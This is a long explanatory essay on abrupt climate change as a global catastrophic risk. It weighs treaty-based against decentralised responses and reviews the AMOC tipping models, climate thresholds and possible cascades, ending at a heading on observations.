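# Abrupt climate change as a global catastrophic risk, and the case for decentralised responses

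## What abrupt climate change is, and what the argument for decentralised action claims

Abrupt climate change is a large change in climate that happens faster than its cause, at a rate set by the climate system itself. Most public discussion of global warming concerns gradual change, in which temperatures rise as greenhouse gases build up over decades. Geological records show that the climate has also changed abruptly. The standard example in the US National Research Council's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2002) is the end of the Younger Dryas cold interval, about 11,500 years ago. Many regions then went through a third to a half of the total change from ice-age to modern conditions, much of it in only a few years.

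Some researchers think that human-made warming could set off shifts of this kind, and that these could become a global catastrophe. The main international response to climate change is through UN treaties, under which nearly 200 states negotiate by consensus, and progress is slow. Other writers therefore argue that cities, regions, communities, firms and single countries should act without waiting for every state to agree. How widely that argument applies depends on which dangers are being considered, and writers often use the terms for them loosely.

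### Fast, irreversible and catastrophic

The National Research Council defined abrupt climate change in two ways. In the technical definition, something pushes the climate system across a threshold, and the system then moves to a new state at its own rate, faster than the cause. The cause can be too small to detect. In the definition meant for public debate, a change is abrupt if it happens so quickly and unexpectedly that societies or ecosystems have difficulty adapting. The changes most likely to matter in this second sense last for years or longer, exceed ordinary climate variability and affect an area of subcontinental size or more. A single hurricane does not qualify, but a lasting jump in the number of hurricanes might.

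The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a time limit instead. *Annex I* (2023), the glossary of its latest synthesis report, defines abrupt climate change as a large-scale change that takes a few decades or less, persists for at least a few decades and has substantial impacts. The definition doesn't mention a threshold. An ice sheet that passes a threshold and then takes several centuries to melt could meet the council's technical test, if the warming behind the melt was slower still, but it would melt too slowly to meet the IPCC's definition.

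Most later work calls such a threshold a tipping point, and the council explained the idea with a ball on a balance. The ball sits in the left-hand dip of a curved track that has a dip on each side and rests on a pivot like a seesaw. A light push on the right arm makes the ball rock and settle back where it was. A harder push sends it over the middle into the right-hand dip, where it stays after the push ends. Physicists call this lasting effect of a temporary push hysteresis. In the climate, warming is the push, and feedbacks (changes that reinforce themselves) carry the system the rest of the way. The council also used the device to show why forecasting is hard. It compared the task to predicting what the balance will do when it is in a box in a dark room and the only evidence of how it works is a set of scratched old recordings of the noises it has made.

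The IPCC defines a tipping point as "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The definition does not require the change to be abrupt or irreversible, and speed, permanence and harm are separate properties. About 8,200 years ago, central Greenland cooled by some 6°C, but the cold spell ended after roughly two centuries, so a change can be fast without being permanent. The loss of the Greenland Ice Sheet would be slow but permanent. It would unfold over centuries and millennia, as Milkoreit (2026) points out in *Governing the unthinkable*, while the decisions that determine whether it happens fall within today's election cycles and budget years.

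The harm from a climate shift depends on the condition of the society it affects as well as on the shift itself. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, describes two similar droughts in the Maya city-state of Caracol. The city showed few signs of breakdown during one, while the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been in the city, which war and inequality had divided by the time of the crisis. This is a single case, and its causes are inferred, but it is a reason not to estimate the scale of a catastrophe from the scale of a climate shift alone.

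A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. An existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risk in terms of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but Kemp objects that this is unworkable because what counts as our potential depends on our values. Kemp also criticises scientific papers for calling warming "existential" or "beyond catastrophic" without defining either term. The argument for decentralised action depends only on the claim that abrupt change could be a global catastrophe, even if it is not an existential risk. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) classes the wider problem of climate change as a potential global catastrophe.

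### Treaties, pledges and free-riding

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 is the parent treaty of the later climate agreements. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate, and Global Tipping Points' *The international climate change regime* (2023) treats tipping points as such a danger. Members meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) and decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a text. *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026) reported that COP31 collapsed in November 2026 without a final deal. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C. Under it, each state writes its own national pledge, a plan for its emissions that it renews every five years. The Global Challenges Foundation judges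 the current pledges to be far below what these goals require.

A stable climate is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. This gives each country a reason to free-ride by enjoying the good and leaving the cost to others. A country with one per cent of the world's population pays the whole cost of its own emission cuts, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. If every government reasons this way, emissions stay high even though all of them would prefer emissions to fall. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2010) summed up the conventional prediction that such a problem stays unsolved unless an outside authority sets each party's duties, checks that they are met and punishes those who fail to meet them. There is no such authority over states.

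### The argument, step by step

The case for decentralised action has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Abrupt climate change could be catastrophic. The section on impact studies and risk estimates tests this.
2. It could arrive sooner than treaties can respond. The sections on climate models and on observations examine how near the thresholds may be.
3. Treaties are slow for structural reasons, chiefly free-riding and the need for consensus, so more skilful diplomacy will not be enough to speed them up. The sections on game theory, laboratory experiments and the treaty record test this.
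4. Local and market action can start sooner. The sections on markets and on cities, regions and communities look at what it has delivered.
5. Such action should therefore complement the treaties. The section on the theory of many centres of action examines this inference, and the section on solar geoengineering takes up the case in which acting alone adds danger.

Under the second premise, emissions have to be cut before the threshold is crossed, though the damage may follow much later. Milkoreit and Willcock (2025), in *Governance of Earth system tipping points*, divide the process into a phase before tipping, a phase of reorganisation that can last from years to millennia, and a phase in which the system settles into its new state. Prevention makes sense only in the first phase. A slow collapse can therefore be as urgent to prevent as a quick one, though it leaves far more time to adapt.

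In the fourth premise, "decentralised" can refer to lower levels of government, communities or markets. Lower levels of government include a region that caps emissions from its power stations or a city that rewrites its building code. Communities are households, villages and associations that organise themselves without orders from above. In markets, firms and buyers respond to prices. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A carbon tax, for example, is decentralised in the market sense because each firm decides where to cut emissions, but a government has to impose it. A country that acts alone also counts as decentralised here because it needs no other state's consent, even though its action may look centralised to its own citizens.

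There is little doubt that such action can start early. *Governing Climate Change Polycentrically* (Jordan, Huitema and colleagues, 2018) cites a count of 1,200 climate laws and policies worldwide by 2017, up from 60 when states signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. More than 100 regional governments had promised to cut emissions by at least 80 per cent by 2050, a more ambitious target than most countries had set. Global emissions had still not peaked when Jordan and colleagues wrote. These laws and promises are evidence that action has started, but the argument for decentralised action needs evidence that it reduces emissions.

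The third and fourth premises are also in tension. If free-riding holds back national governments, it ought to hold back a city even more, because a city receives a smaller share of the global benefit than its country does. Jordan and colleagues list free-riding among the possible weaknesses of dispersed governance, along with leakage, in which emissions cut in one place reappear in another. Anyone who blames the treaties' slowness on free-riding therefore needs to explain why a mayor or a company would behave differently. The usual answer is that some local action is worthwhile for its local benefits alone, such as lower heating bills or better health among people who cycle to work, but this explains only some kinds of action.

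### Complement or replacement

The weak form of the argument is that decentralised action adds to what treaties achieve, and the strong form is that it can replace treaties. Ostrom supported the weak form and called global efforts "a necessary part of the long-term solution". According to Jordan and colleagues, others who studied the new initiatives often saw them as alternatives to a gridlocked global regime.

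The strong claim needs much more evidence than the weak one. The weak claim is true if local action achieves something and does not undermine the treaties, while the strong claim is true only if local action without a common agreement would cut emissions far enough and soon enough. Failed summits make the strong claim more attractive but no more likely to be true, since the failure of one approach is not evidence that another will suffice.

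Much of the reaction to COP31 falls between the two. Abramson (2026), in *Columbia Climate School Dean*, argued that action cannot wait for unanimity. German researchers and campaigners called on ambitious countries to form coalitions at future UN talks, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Alliance of climate-ambitious countries needed as COP31 ends without deal* (2026). Such a coalition would still depend on agreement between states, but fewer of them. Eco-Business' *Climate summits need radical reform* describes a rival proposal, which would keep the global process but replace unanimity with majority voting and give cities and businesses a larger role.

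Lane (2018), in *Abrupt Climate Change*, takes the opposing view that only global coordination is adequate. Firms and investors in rich countries want steady growth and resist radical energy policy, while governments in poor countries need cheap energy and fear unrest without it. Lane concludes that only states acting together, with money for the poorer ones, can overcome both kinds of resistance, and wants the UN climate secretariat to become an agency that manages rapid decarbonisation. Lane also cites the scale of the task, estimating that a 40 per cent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions would take about 16,000 solar plants the size of the giant one at Ouarzazate in Morocco.

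Lane also concedes that such coordination is very hard to achieve and that any government can defect from it. So the paper gives reasons to think coordination is necessary, but few to think it is likely. A defender of the weak claim can accept most of this and disagree with Lane about markets, which Lane treats mainly as an obstacle. Kemp, who is no optimist, credits the falling price and growing use of renewable energy with making the worst emissions scenario increasingly unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with seeing markets only as an obstacle. This does not show that markets would have had the same effect without public policy.

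### Four tasks

"Climate action" covers several jobs with different incentives, so an argument that works for one may fail for another. The table divides climate action into four jobs.

| Task | What it includes | Where most of the benefit falls |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | Burning less fossil fuel, protecting forests, removing carbon dioxide from the air | Worldwide, with some side benefits nearby |
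| Watching for warning signs | Measuring oceans, ice and forests for evidence that a threshold is near | Worldwide, since anyone can use the findings |
| Preparing for impacts | Sea walls, heat plans, food reserves, planned relocation | Mainly local |
| Intervening directly in the climate | Solar geoengineering: reflecting a little more sunlight back to space | Worldwide, and the harms spread as widely |

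Free-riding is a bigger problem for cutting emissions than for any other task, and cutting emissions matters most for prevention. Milkoreit and Willcock call a rapid phase-out of greenhouse gases the single most important measure against tipping. The Amazon and coral reefs are partial exceptions. Deforestation pushes the Amazon towards its threshold and pollution does the same to reefs, so people in those regions have some control over the danger that no one else has. Even so, the Amazon is more than a local problem, since the rainforest spans eight countries.

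Monitoring does not need universal agreement, because one well-funded programme can serve everyone. But it is a public good, so each government may hope that another will pay for it. Global Tipping Points' *The multiple sales of tipping point governance* (2023) suggests that regional bodies are often best placed to detect early signals, in part because they can draw on local and Indigenous knowledge. Evidence that an ocean current is weakening, for example, concerns several continents and may not show when the change will come, whereas a storm or flood alert warns a particular area about the next few hours or days.

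Preparation suits decentralised action best, because a town that builds a sea wall gets most of the protection it pays for. Global Tipping Points also expects most adaptation to take place at local, national and regional levels, but leaves finance and international migration to global frameworks. Local planners also depend on knowledge that they cannot produce themselves. Milkoreit and Willcock note that northern Europe could keep getting warmer and wetter, or could turn sharply colder and drier within decades. A city can hardly afford to prepare fully for both. Preparation also cannot prevent some losses. The IPCC uses the term "hard" adaptation limit for the point at which no adaptive action can avoid an intolerable risk.

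Actors have an incentive to do too little about emissions, but a single actor might do too much solar geoengineering without the consent of the others. Kemp describes the best-known method, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as the cheapest and riskiest form of large-scale intervention. If a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, decades of warming could arrive within years, and the intervention itself would have caused an abrupt climate change.

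## Climate models: how the Atlantic circulation and other systems could tip

The case for decentralised action assumes that abrupt change could come before treaties can prevent it. Most of the evidence for this comes from models, because no modern instrument has recorded an ice sheet or an ocean circulation tipping. The best-studied candidate is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic and returns cold water south at depth. In winter the warm water loses heat to the air, becomes denser and sinks. The heat it gives up helps keep north-west Europe mild for its latitude.

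### Stommel's two boxes

In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel explained why such a circulation could have a threshold. He pictured the Atlantic as two boxes of well-mixed water, one near the equator and one near the pole, with water flowing between them. The flow depends on how much denser the polar water is. Cold makes the polar water denser, which drives the flow, while rain and meltwater make it fresher and lighter, which weakens it. The flow also brings salt from the tropics, so if it slows, less salt reaches the polar box, the water there gets lighter, and the flow slows further. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback.

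The simplest version of the model keeps the temperature contrast between the boxes fixed. Let x be the effect of the salinity contrast on density, as a fraction of the effect of the temperature contrast. The flow is then 1 − x. Let f be the freshwater input, in scaled units. Fresh water builds up the salinity contrast at the rate f, and the flow removes it at the rate x(1 − x), which is the contrast multiplied by the flow. The circulation is steady when the two rates balance:

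f = x(1 − x)

The "on" state is the solution with x at most 0.5. In the "off" state, salinity outweighs temperature (x is above 1) and a weak flow runs backwards. This flow also mixes the boxes, so the balance in this state is f = x(x − 1).

| Freshwater input f | x in the "on" state | Flow in the "on" state | Flow in the "off" state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.14 |
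| 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.21 |
| 0.30 | none | none | −0.24 |

Raising the freshwater input f from 0.16 to 0.24 reduces the flow x by 0.2, and raising it by another 0.01 reduces the flow by another 0.1. The threshold is 0.25, the largest value x(1 − x) can take. Above it, the flow can't remove the salinity contrast as fast as it builds up. The "on" state has no stable flow between 0.5 and zero, so the circulation runs down from half its full strength to the weak backward flow.

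Reducing the fresh water slightly doesn't undo the collapse. At f = 0.16 the model can run at 0.8 or at −0.14, depending on its history, and the "off" state disappears only when f falls to 0. The National Research Council illustrated this hysteresis with a ball on a balance. The return point is exactly zero because the model holds temperature fixed. *The sensitivity and stability of the ocean's thermohaline circulation* works through a fuller version in which temperature also responds. On that version's scale, two stable states exist between 0.600 and 1.052, so the freshwater input has to fall to 57 per cent of its collapse value before the circulation restarts.

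The equation also shows how a chance event can cause a collapse. At f = 0.16 it has another solution, x = 0.8, which is unstable because a slightly larger x weakens the flow, which lets x grow further. This solution is the boundary between the two states. A burst of meltwater that pushed x from 0.2 to beyond 0.8 would shut the circulation down, even if the steady input stayed well below 0.25. At f = 0.24 the "on" state is at x = 0.4 and the boundary is at 0.6, so a push one third as large is enough.

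Warming can have the same effect without any extra fresh water. The scaled input f varies inversely with the square of the temperature contrast, because a smaller contrast both weakens the flow and makes a given amount of salt matter more. The Arctic is warming faster than the tropics, which shrinks the contrast. If f is 0.21 and the flow is 0.7, a 10 per cent fall in the contrast raises f to 0.26, past the threshold. *Cusp Bifurcation in Conceptual Thermohaline Circulation Model* (2026) treats this as a "thermal threshold", separate from the freshwater one.

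Larger models have reproduced the two states of the two-box model, which can't by itself establish how the real Atlantic behaves. *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Dijkstra, 2026), a review, concludes that the evidence has broadened and that today's AMOC has more than one stable state. Whether a collapse would last may depend on the carbon dioxide level. In simulations described in ECO Magazine's *AMOC Collapse Could Turn Southern Ocean into Carbon Source*, researchers shut the AMOC down by adding fresh water, then stopped adding it. The circulation recovered fully at the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million (ppm) but stayed off at 350 ppm or more. The air now holds about 430 ppm.

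### From a warmer surface to a shutdown

In current climate models, the collapse of the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) starts with a change in winter mixing. Cold air over the Labrador, Irminger and Nordic Seas makes the surface water so dense that it mixes with the water below, down to about 1,000 metres. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026) explain in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* that when the air warms, the sea loses less heat, so the surface water stays lighter and the mixing becomes shallower. Over these areas, the change in heat loss is at least ten times as large as the change in fresh water, even with meltwater from Greenland included. Heat therefore sets off the process, although salt later dominates it.

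Two feedbacks involving salt then take over. In Stommel's feedback, a weaker circulation delivers less salt, which weakens it further. The second feedback is local. Deep mixing normally brings salty water up from below, and when it weakens, rain and melted ice collect in a light surface layer that further reduces mixing. In the models, the mixed layer shrinks from about 1,000 metres to less than 200 within 20 to 30 years.

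The overturning continues for decades after deep mixing stops. A pressure difference between the western and eastern sides of the Atlantic, one to two kilometres down, drives the deep southward current. Deep mixing maintains this difference by supplying dense water along the western side. Without that supply, the difference takes about 50 years to disappear, and then the deep current and the sinking that feeds it both stop. This happens only if mixing fails at every site, because the Nordic Seas alone can sustain a weakened circulation. The whole shutdown takes 50 to 100 years.

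Other parts of the climate respond as the circulation weakens, but mostly do not counteract the weakening. As the ocean carries less heat north, the atmosphere carries more, which further reduces the sea's heat loss. Growing sea ice leaves salt in the water, which could revive the mixing. In the models, however, this salt release begins only after the mixing has stopped, and it is too weak to have prevented the mixing from stopping.

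### Model runs to 2300

Most projections end in 2100, so they can easily miss a process this slow. In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025) analysed all 20 available CMIP6 scenario runs that continued to 2300 or 2500, which came from ten models. CMIP6 is an international project in which modelling centres simulate the same emissions scenarios. One sverdrup (Sv) is a flow of a million cubic metres of water a second. The team counted a shutdown when the flow at 26°N fell below 6 Sv at the depth of its twentieth-century maximum and less than 2.5 Sv was still moving north beneath the surface mixed layer.

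| Emissions scenario | Shutdown in the extended runs | Estimated share of all CMIP6 models heading for shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| High (SSP5-8.5) | All 9 models | 70% |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 2 of 14 simulations with one model, 0 of 5 with another | 37% |
| Low, in line with the Paris Agreement (SSP1-2.6) | 2 of 9 models | 25% |

The last column is an extrapolation. In every extended run where the AMOC had weakened to less than about 10 Sv by 2100, it later shut down, so the team applied that threshold to the models whose runs stop in 2100. In three models the AMOC was still above 10 Sv in 2100 but shut down later, so the method may undercount shutdowns. The paper's closing paragraph originally gave lower shares, which Drijfhout (2025), in *Corrigendum*, replaced with the figures above.

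These percentages are shares of models, not the odds of a shutdown. Climate models share errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be. The high-emissions result is the firmest because it appears in all nine models. The low-emissions result depends on two models, and in one of them, MRI-ESM2-0, the circulation declines similarly under high and low emissions. Drijfhout and colleagues infer that this model may have crossed its threshold before 2050, possibly around the start of the century. If the real Atlantic behaves like this model, even fast emissions cuts could come too late to prevent an AMOC shutdown.

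In the intermediate scenario, chance affected whether the circulation shut down. The 14 simulations with a single model differed only slightly in their starting conditions, yet two ended in shutdown and the others recovered. Counting outcomes this way gives only a rough probability, because full climate models take too much computing time to run hundreds of times. In *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models*, Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues (2026) call the probability of a collapse under global warming "poorly constrained". They are developing a way to estimate it with less computation. Their method repeatedly drops the simulations furthest from collapse, replaces them with copies of those closer to it, and runs the copies on with new random disturbances. So far they have applied it to a simplified ocean model with only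 latitude and depth.

Drijfhout and colleagues do not call the shutdown abrupt because it takes longer than the few decades in the IPCC's definition. The loss of deep mixing is fast enough to qualify, and it would rapidly cool the northern Atlantic even if the AMOC survived. In many of the models, the mixing stops within the next decade or two. National pledges under the Paris Agreement run in five-year cycles, so on that timetable states would have two to four rounds of pledges left before the decisive loss of mixing.

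### The speed of warming

In Stommel's model the circulation fails when f passes a certain level, however slowly it gets there. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, describes two other ways for a system to tip. Random disturbances can push it out of its current state, as in the 14 simulations. Or conditions can change faster than the system can adjust, so that it tips even though the same change at a slower pace would not have tipped it. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping, and *Basin bifurcations, oscillatory instability and rate-induced thresholds for AMOC* (2019) examines it in a box model of the global ocean.

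van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, looked for it in a full climate model, the Community Earth System Model. The three Utrecht University researchers raised carbon dioxide in a straight line from the pre-industrial level to about four times that level, at three different speeds.

| Rise in CO2 per year | Length of the run | Warming when the collapse began |
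|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | No collapse, even at 5.5°C |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | 2.0°C |
| 5.0 ppm | 175 years | 2.0°C |

From 2015 to 2025 the real concentration rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year, close to the middle speed.

Under slow warming, the surface and the deep ocean grew lighter together, so surface water could still sink. The circulation then strengthened because more evaporation made the warmer Atlantic saltier and retreating sea ice left less meltwater in the sinking region. The retreat also uncovered the Labrador Sea. Deep mixing began there around year 770, and the AMOC soon strengthened by about 3 Sv. In the runs with faster warming, the surface grew lighter before the deep ocean did, and the sinking stopped.

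The team reproduced the effect in a five-box model, where the circulation can withstand up to 0.486 Sv of fresh water if there is no warming, but only 0.342 Sv once the air over the northern Atlantic is 5°C warmer. They set the freshwater input at 0.45 Sv, so a warming of 5°C should cause a collapse however fast it happens. They added the evaporation effect by letting each degree of ocean warming reduce the input by 0.04 Sv. When the air warmed by 0.01°C a year, the northern ocean eventually warmed by 3.17°C, the input fell to 0.32 Sv, and the circulation survived. At 0.05°C a year, the amount of fresh water the circulation could withstand fell faster than the input did, and the circulation collapsed before the air reached the same final temperature.

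The figure of 2°C depends heavily on how the experiment began. In the full model, the AMOC collapses without warming only when about 0.5 Sv of extra fresh water is added, some 65 times the current melt from Greenland. Van Westen and colleagues think this makes the model unrealistically stable, so they started their runs with 0.45 Sv already added, close to the limit. When they added 0.18 Sv instead, the AMOC recovered in a medium-emissions scenario that had shut it down with 0.45 Sv. The experiment is therefore good evidence that speed can matter, but it doesn't reliably show the temperature at which the AMOC would collapse.

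In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer raised a more basic objection. The first draft compared the slow run only with standard emissions scenarios, which differ from it in the amount and mix of gases as well as in speed. The reviewer asked for a faster run to the same concentration, and the published paper meets the objection by comparing three speeds. Another reviewer asked whether the numbers would carry over to other models. *Rate-dependent Tipping of the AMOC under CO2 increase* (Terpstra, Falkena and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in a simpler model, but only from about seven times the pre-industrial concentration.

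Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, found that the speed of warming made almost no difference in another full model, which includes a melting Greenland Ice Sheet. When they warmed it by 0.2°C per decade, the AMOC weakened from 17 Sv by about 1.6 Sv per degree, to roughly 6 Sv at 7°C and 3 Sv at 10°C. Doubling or tripling the emissions hardly changed its strength at a given temperature. The AMOC had collapsed by the 6 Sv standard, but it never passed a point of no return, and it recovered along with the temperature when the team cooled the planet again. Deep mixing helped to sustain it by moving to the western Nordic Seas and to new sites in the Arctic, where sea ice had retreated.

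The two results conflict less over the speed of warming than they appear to. Guo and colleagues' slowest warming was still about six times as fast as the slow Utrecht run, so they did not test the pace at which the Utrecht AMOC survived. One of the two faster Utrecht runs warmed twice as fast as the other, but the temperatures at which the AMOC collapsed differed by only 0.03°C. The main disagreement is over whether fast warming leads to a lasting collapse at all. The Utrecht researchers leave that partly open. They avoid the term "tipping point" for these collapses because the circulation might recover after the simulations end.

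The range that matters for policy is between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year, and nobody has found where the safe limit lies within it. In Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*, the oceanographer Jenny Mecking cautioned that the Utrecht study cannot by itself establish a safe rate. If speed matters, a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided now protects the AMOC more than a tonne avoided in 2050. That favours whoever can start soonest, and advocates of decentralised action say cities and firms can. But the ocean responds to the world's total emissions, which an early start in a few places reduces only slightly.

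### How much of the circulation would survive

Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*. They examined 34 models after an instant quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and seven of them after an added flow of 0.3 Sv of fresh water into the North Atlantic. Ninety years after the quadrupling, the AMOC had weakened by between 20 and 81 per cent, with an average of 54 per cent, but had not stopped in any model.

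The Atlantic circulation continues in the models because strong westerly winds around Antarctica draw deep water up to the surface, and the same volume must sink somewhere else. Sinking in the Atlantic could stop only if the Pacific took over. A Pacific overturning circulation appeared in 91 per cent of the models after the quadrupling of carbon dioxide, but it was too weak to replace the Atlantic one. Baker and colleagues conclude that a collapse this century is unlikely.

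That is compatible with most of what Drijfhout and colleagues found. Their shutdowns come after 2100 and leave a flow of 1 to 6 Sv. An 81 per cent loss from 17 Sv would leave about 3 Sv. Baker and colleagues initially described a collapse as a fall to zero or a reversal. In *Author Correction* (2025) they specified that, in their conclusion about this century, it means a fall below 6 Sv. The two teams therefore agree that some overturning persists, but its practical importance depends on how much heat it carries. In the runs to 2300, the remaining flow is confined to the top 200 metres or less and turns back in the subtropics. Heat transport at 26°N falls to between 20 and 40 per cent of today's observed value, and the ocean north of 45°N releases less than a fifth of the heat it does now. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks write that this has the same effect on Europe's climate as losing the whole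 AMOC.

All of this depends on whether the circulation in the models is as stable as the real one. For years most specialists suspected that it was too stable. Many models have errors in salinity that favour a steady circulation, nearly all omit the growing melt from Greenland, and their grids are too coarse for eddies, the ocean's equivalent of weather systems. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks ask whether the newest models are instead too unstable. Measurements show no clear long-term decline in the AMOC. Some of the models also warm too much for a given rise in carbon dioxide, and respond too strongly when air pollution that reflects sunlight clears. Either error could make the modelled AMOC collapse too early, or collapse when the real one would not.

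Sybren Drijfhout led the study of the runs to 2300, so he is testing his own result. He and Sanchez-Franks propose checks on each step in the chain of causes, but they don't claim that the models are probably too unstable. The first check is whether the layering of the water in the models' mixing regions matches measurements from the early twenty-first century. If the models layer the water too strongly from the start, a small amount of warming would be enough to end the mixing. Until someone makes these checks, the models are grounds for treating a shutdown as a serious possibility that becomes more likely as emissions rise, but not for predicting when it would happen.

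### Ice, forests, reefs and clouds

The AMOC is one of more than 20 systems that researchers think could tip. The most widely used thresholds come from *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022), which combined evidence from models, observations and past climates. The table lists the paper's central estimates from the fastest change to the slowest, with ranges in brackets. Temperatures are given as warming above the pre-industrial level.

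| System | Threshold | Time the change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2) | About 10 years |
| Deep mixing in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years (5–50) |
| AMOC | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) |
| West African monsoon | 2.8°C (2–3.5) | 50 years (10–500) |
| Permafrost, large-scale collapse | 4°C (3–6) | 50 years (10–300) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6) | 100 years (50–200) |
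| Permafrost, local abrupt thaw | 1.5°C (1–2.3) | 200 years (100–300) |
| West Antarctic Ice Sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Greenland Ice Sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |

The ranges are wide, and the lower ends matter most for anyone trying to avoid the thresholds. Global temperature in 2024 was 1.55°C above the pre-industrial average, which already falls within several of the ranges, although one year doesn't establish the long-term level.

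Coral reefs are the clearest case of a threshold the world has reached. Corals live on food from algae in their tissue and expel the algae when the water gets too hot. A reef dies if heatwaves return before it has recovered. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, warm-water reefs have passed their tipping point and may stop functioning as reefs within a decade. Saving them would require limiting how long warming stays above 1.5°C and eventually bringing it back below 1°C. Their loss would devastate marine life but add little to global warming.

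The ice sheets, by contrast, change extremely slowly and are almost impossible to restore. As Greenland's ice melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level, where warm seawater can undercut it. As the edge retreats, it exposes thicker ice that flows out more quickly. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, Greenland had lost more than 20 per cent of its ice by the time warming reached 6°C, enough to raise sea level by about 1.5 metres. It went on losing ice after temperatures levelled off. When the planet had cooled to its pre-industrial temperature, the AMOC had recovered, but the ice sheet was still much smaller than before.

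Each ice sheet probably has more than one threshold. Lohmann cites simulations in which Greenland has four stable states, including some where only the northern or southern part remains. Antarctica, which is larger and more varied, would probably also break up in steps. If so, losing one part would not be a reason to stop trying to save the rest.

Permafrost is ground that stays frozen all year, and it holds carbon from the remains of ancient plants. When it thaws, microbes turn that carbon into carbon dioxide and methane, which cause more warming. Abrupt thaw happens where ice in the soil melts and the ground slumps or fills with ponds. It occurs in many separate places, so its global effect builds up gradually even though each collapse is sudden. A large-scale collapse, in which heat from the microbes speeds the thaw, would require much more warming. Cooling can freeze the ground again,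 but plants would take thousands of years to put the carbon back.

The Amazon produces part of its own rain, because water released by its trees falls again further inland. Drought, fire and clearing reduce the number of trees and therefore the rain. The 2022 threshold is for warming alone, but the Global Tipping Points Report 2025 warns that warming and deforestation together could cause widespread dieback at below 2°C. The forest may not fail all at once. Lohmann notes that large ecosystems can adapt to a water shortage by thinning into patches, or survive in one region while collapsing in another. Forest can regrow if the rain returns, so its loss is more reversible than that of an ice sheet, but the species it loses will not come back.

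It is less certain that monsoons could tip. Moist air rising over land releases heat as its vapour condenses, which draws in more moist air from the sea, so a monsoon can in principle switch between strong and weak states. In West Africa the shift might bring more rain and greener land to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, so crossing a threshold isn't always harmful to everyone. The 2022 assessment found too little evidence to set a threshold for the Indian monsoon.

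The loss of low cloud decks is the most speculative case and could be among the most dangerous. These clouds cover large areas of subtropical ocean and reflect sunlight. They persist by losing heat from their tops, and a high enough concentration of greenhouse gases blocks that loss. Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2019) simulated a patch of such cloud and found that it broke up at about 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, adding roughly 8°C to global warming. It re-formed only when the concentration fell far below that level. The simulation covered a small area and represented the rest of the climate simply, and 1,200 ppm is nearly three times today's concentration.

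### Cascades

One system's tipping could push another over its threshold. In the usual example, as the Global Challenges Foundation describes it, meltwater from the Greenland ice sheet alters the density of the Labrador Sea and disturbs the AMOC, after which distant rainforests dry out and monsoons shift. Each step has a plausible mechanism, but the evidence on how strong these effects are is uneven.

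The best-supported cascade is within the Atlantic, where the end of deep mixing leads to the end of the overturning some decades later. The link from Greenland to the AMOC looks weaker. The ice sheet now adds about 0.01 Sv of fresh water, while modellers typically use 0.3 Sv to force a major weakening. Guo and colleagues included realistic melt and found no tipping. Drijfhout and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of several models run with and without Greenland's meltwater. The AMOC shut down after 2100 in half of the models under high emissions and in none under medium emissions, and the meltwater mattered less than the warming itself. Newer models that resolve eddies suggest meltwater has a larger effect, so its importance is still uncertain.

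Some links are stabilising. A weaker AMOC brings less heat to Greenland, which slows the melting there. Lohmann also lists meltwater from Antarctica and warming of the Indian Ocean as influences that could stabilise the AMOC. Other links would amplify the damage. Simulations described by ECO Magazine suggest that an AMOC collapse could turn the Southern Ocean from a carbon sink into a carbon source. Lohmann considers the size of most of these interactions still highly uncertain. A chain of tipping events across the planet is possible, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is.

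Several systems could also tip in the same period without any of them causing the others, because the same greenhouse gases are warming them all. Unlike a cascade, this doesn't depend on the uncertain links between systems. Cutting global emissions therefore lowers the risk for every system, whereas protecting the Amazon rainforest lowers it mainly for the Amazon.

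## Observations: past abrupt changes, ocean measurements and early-warning signals

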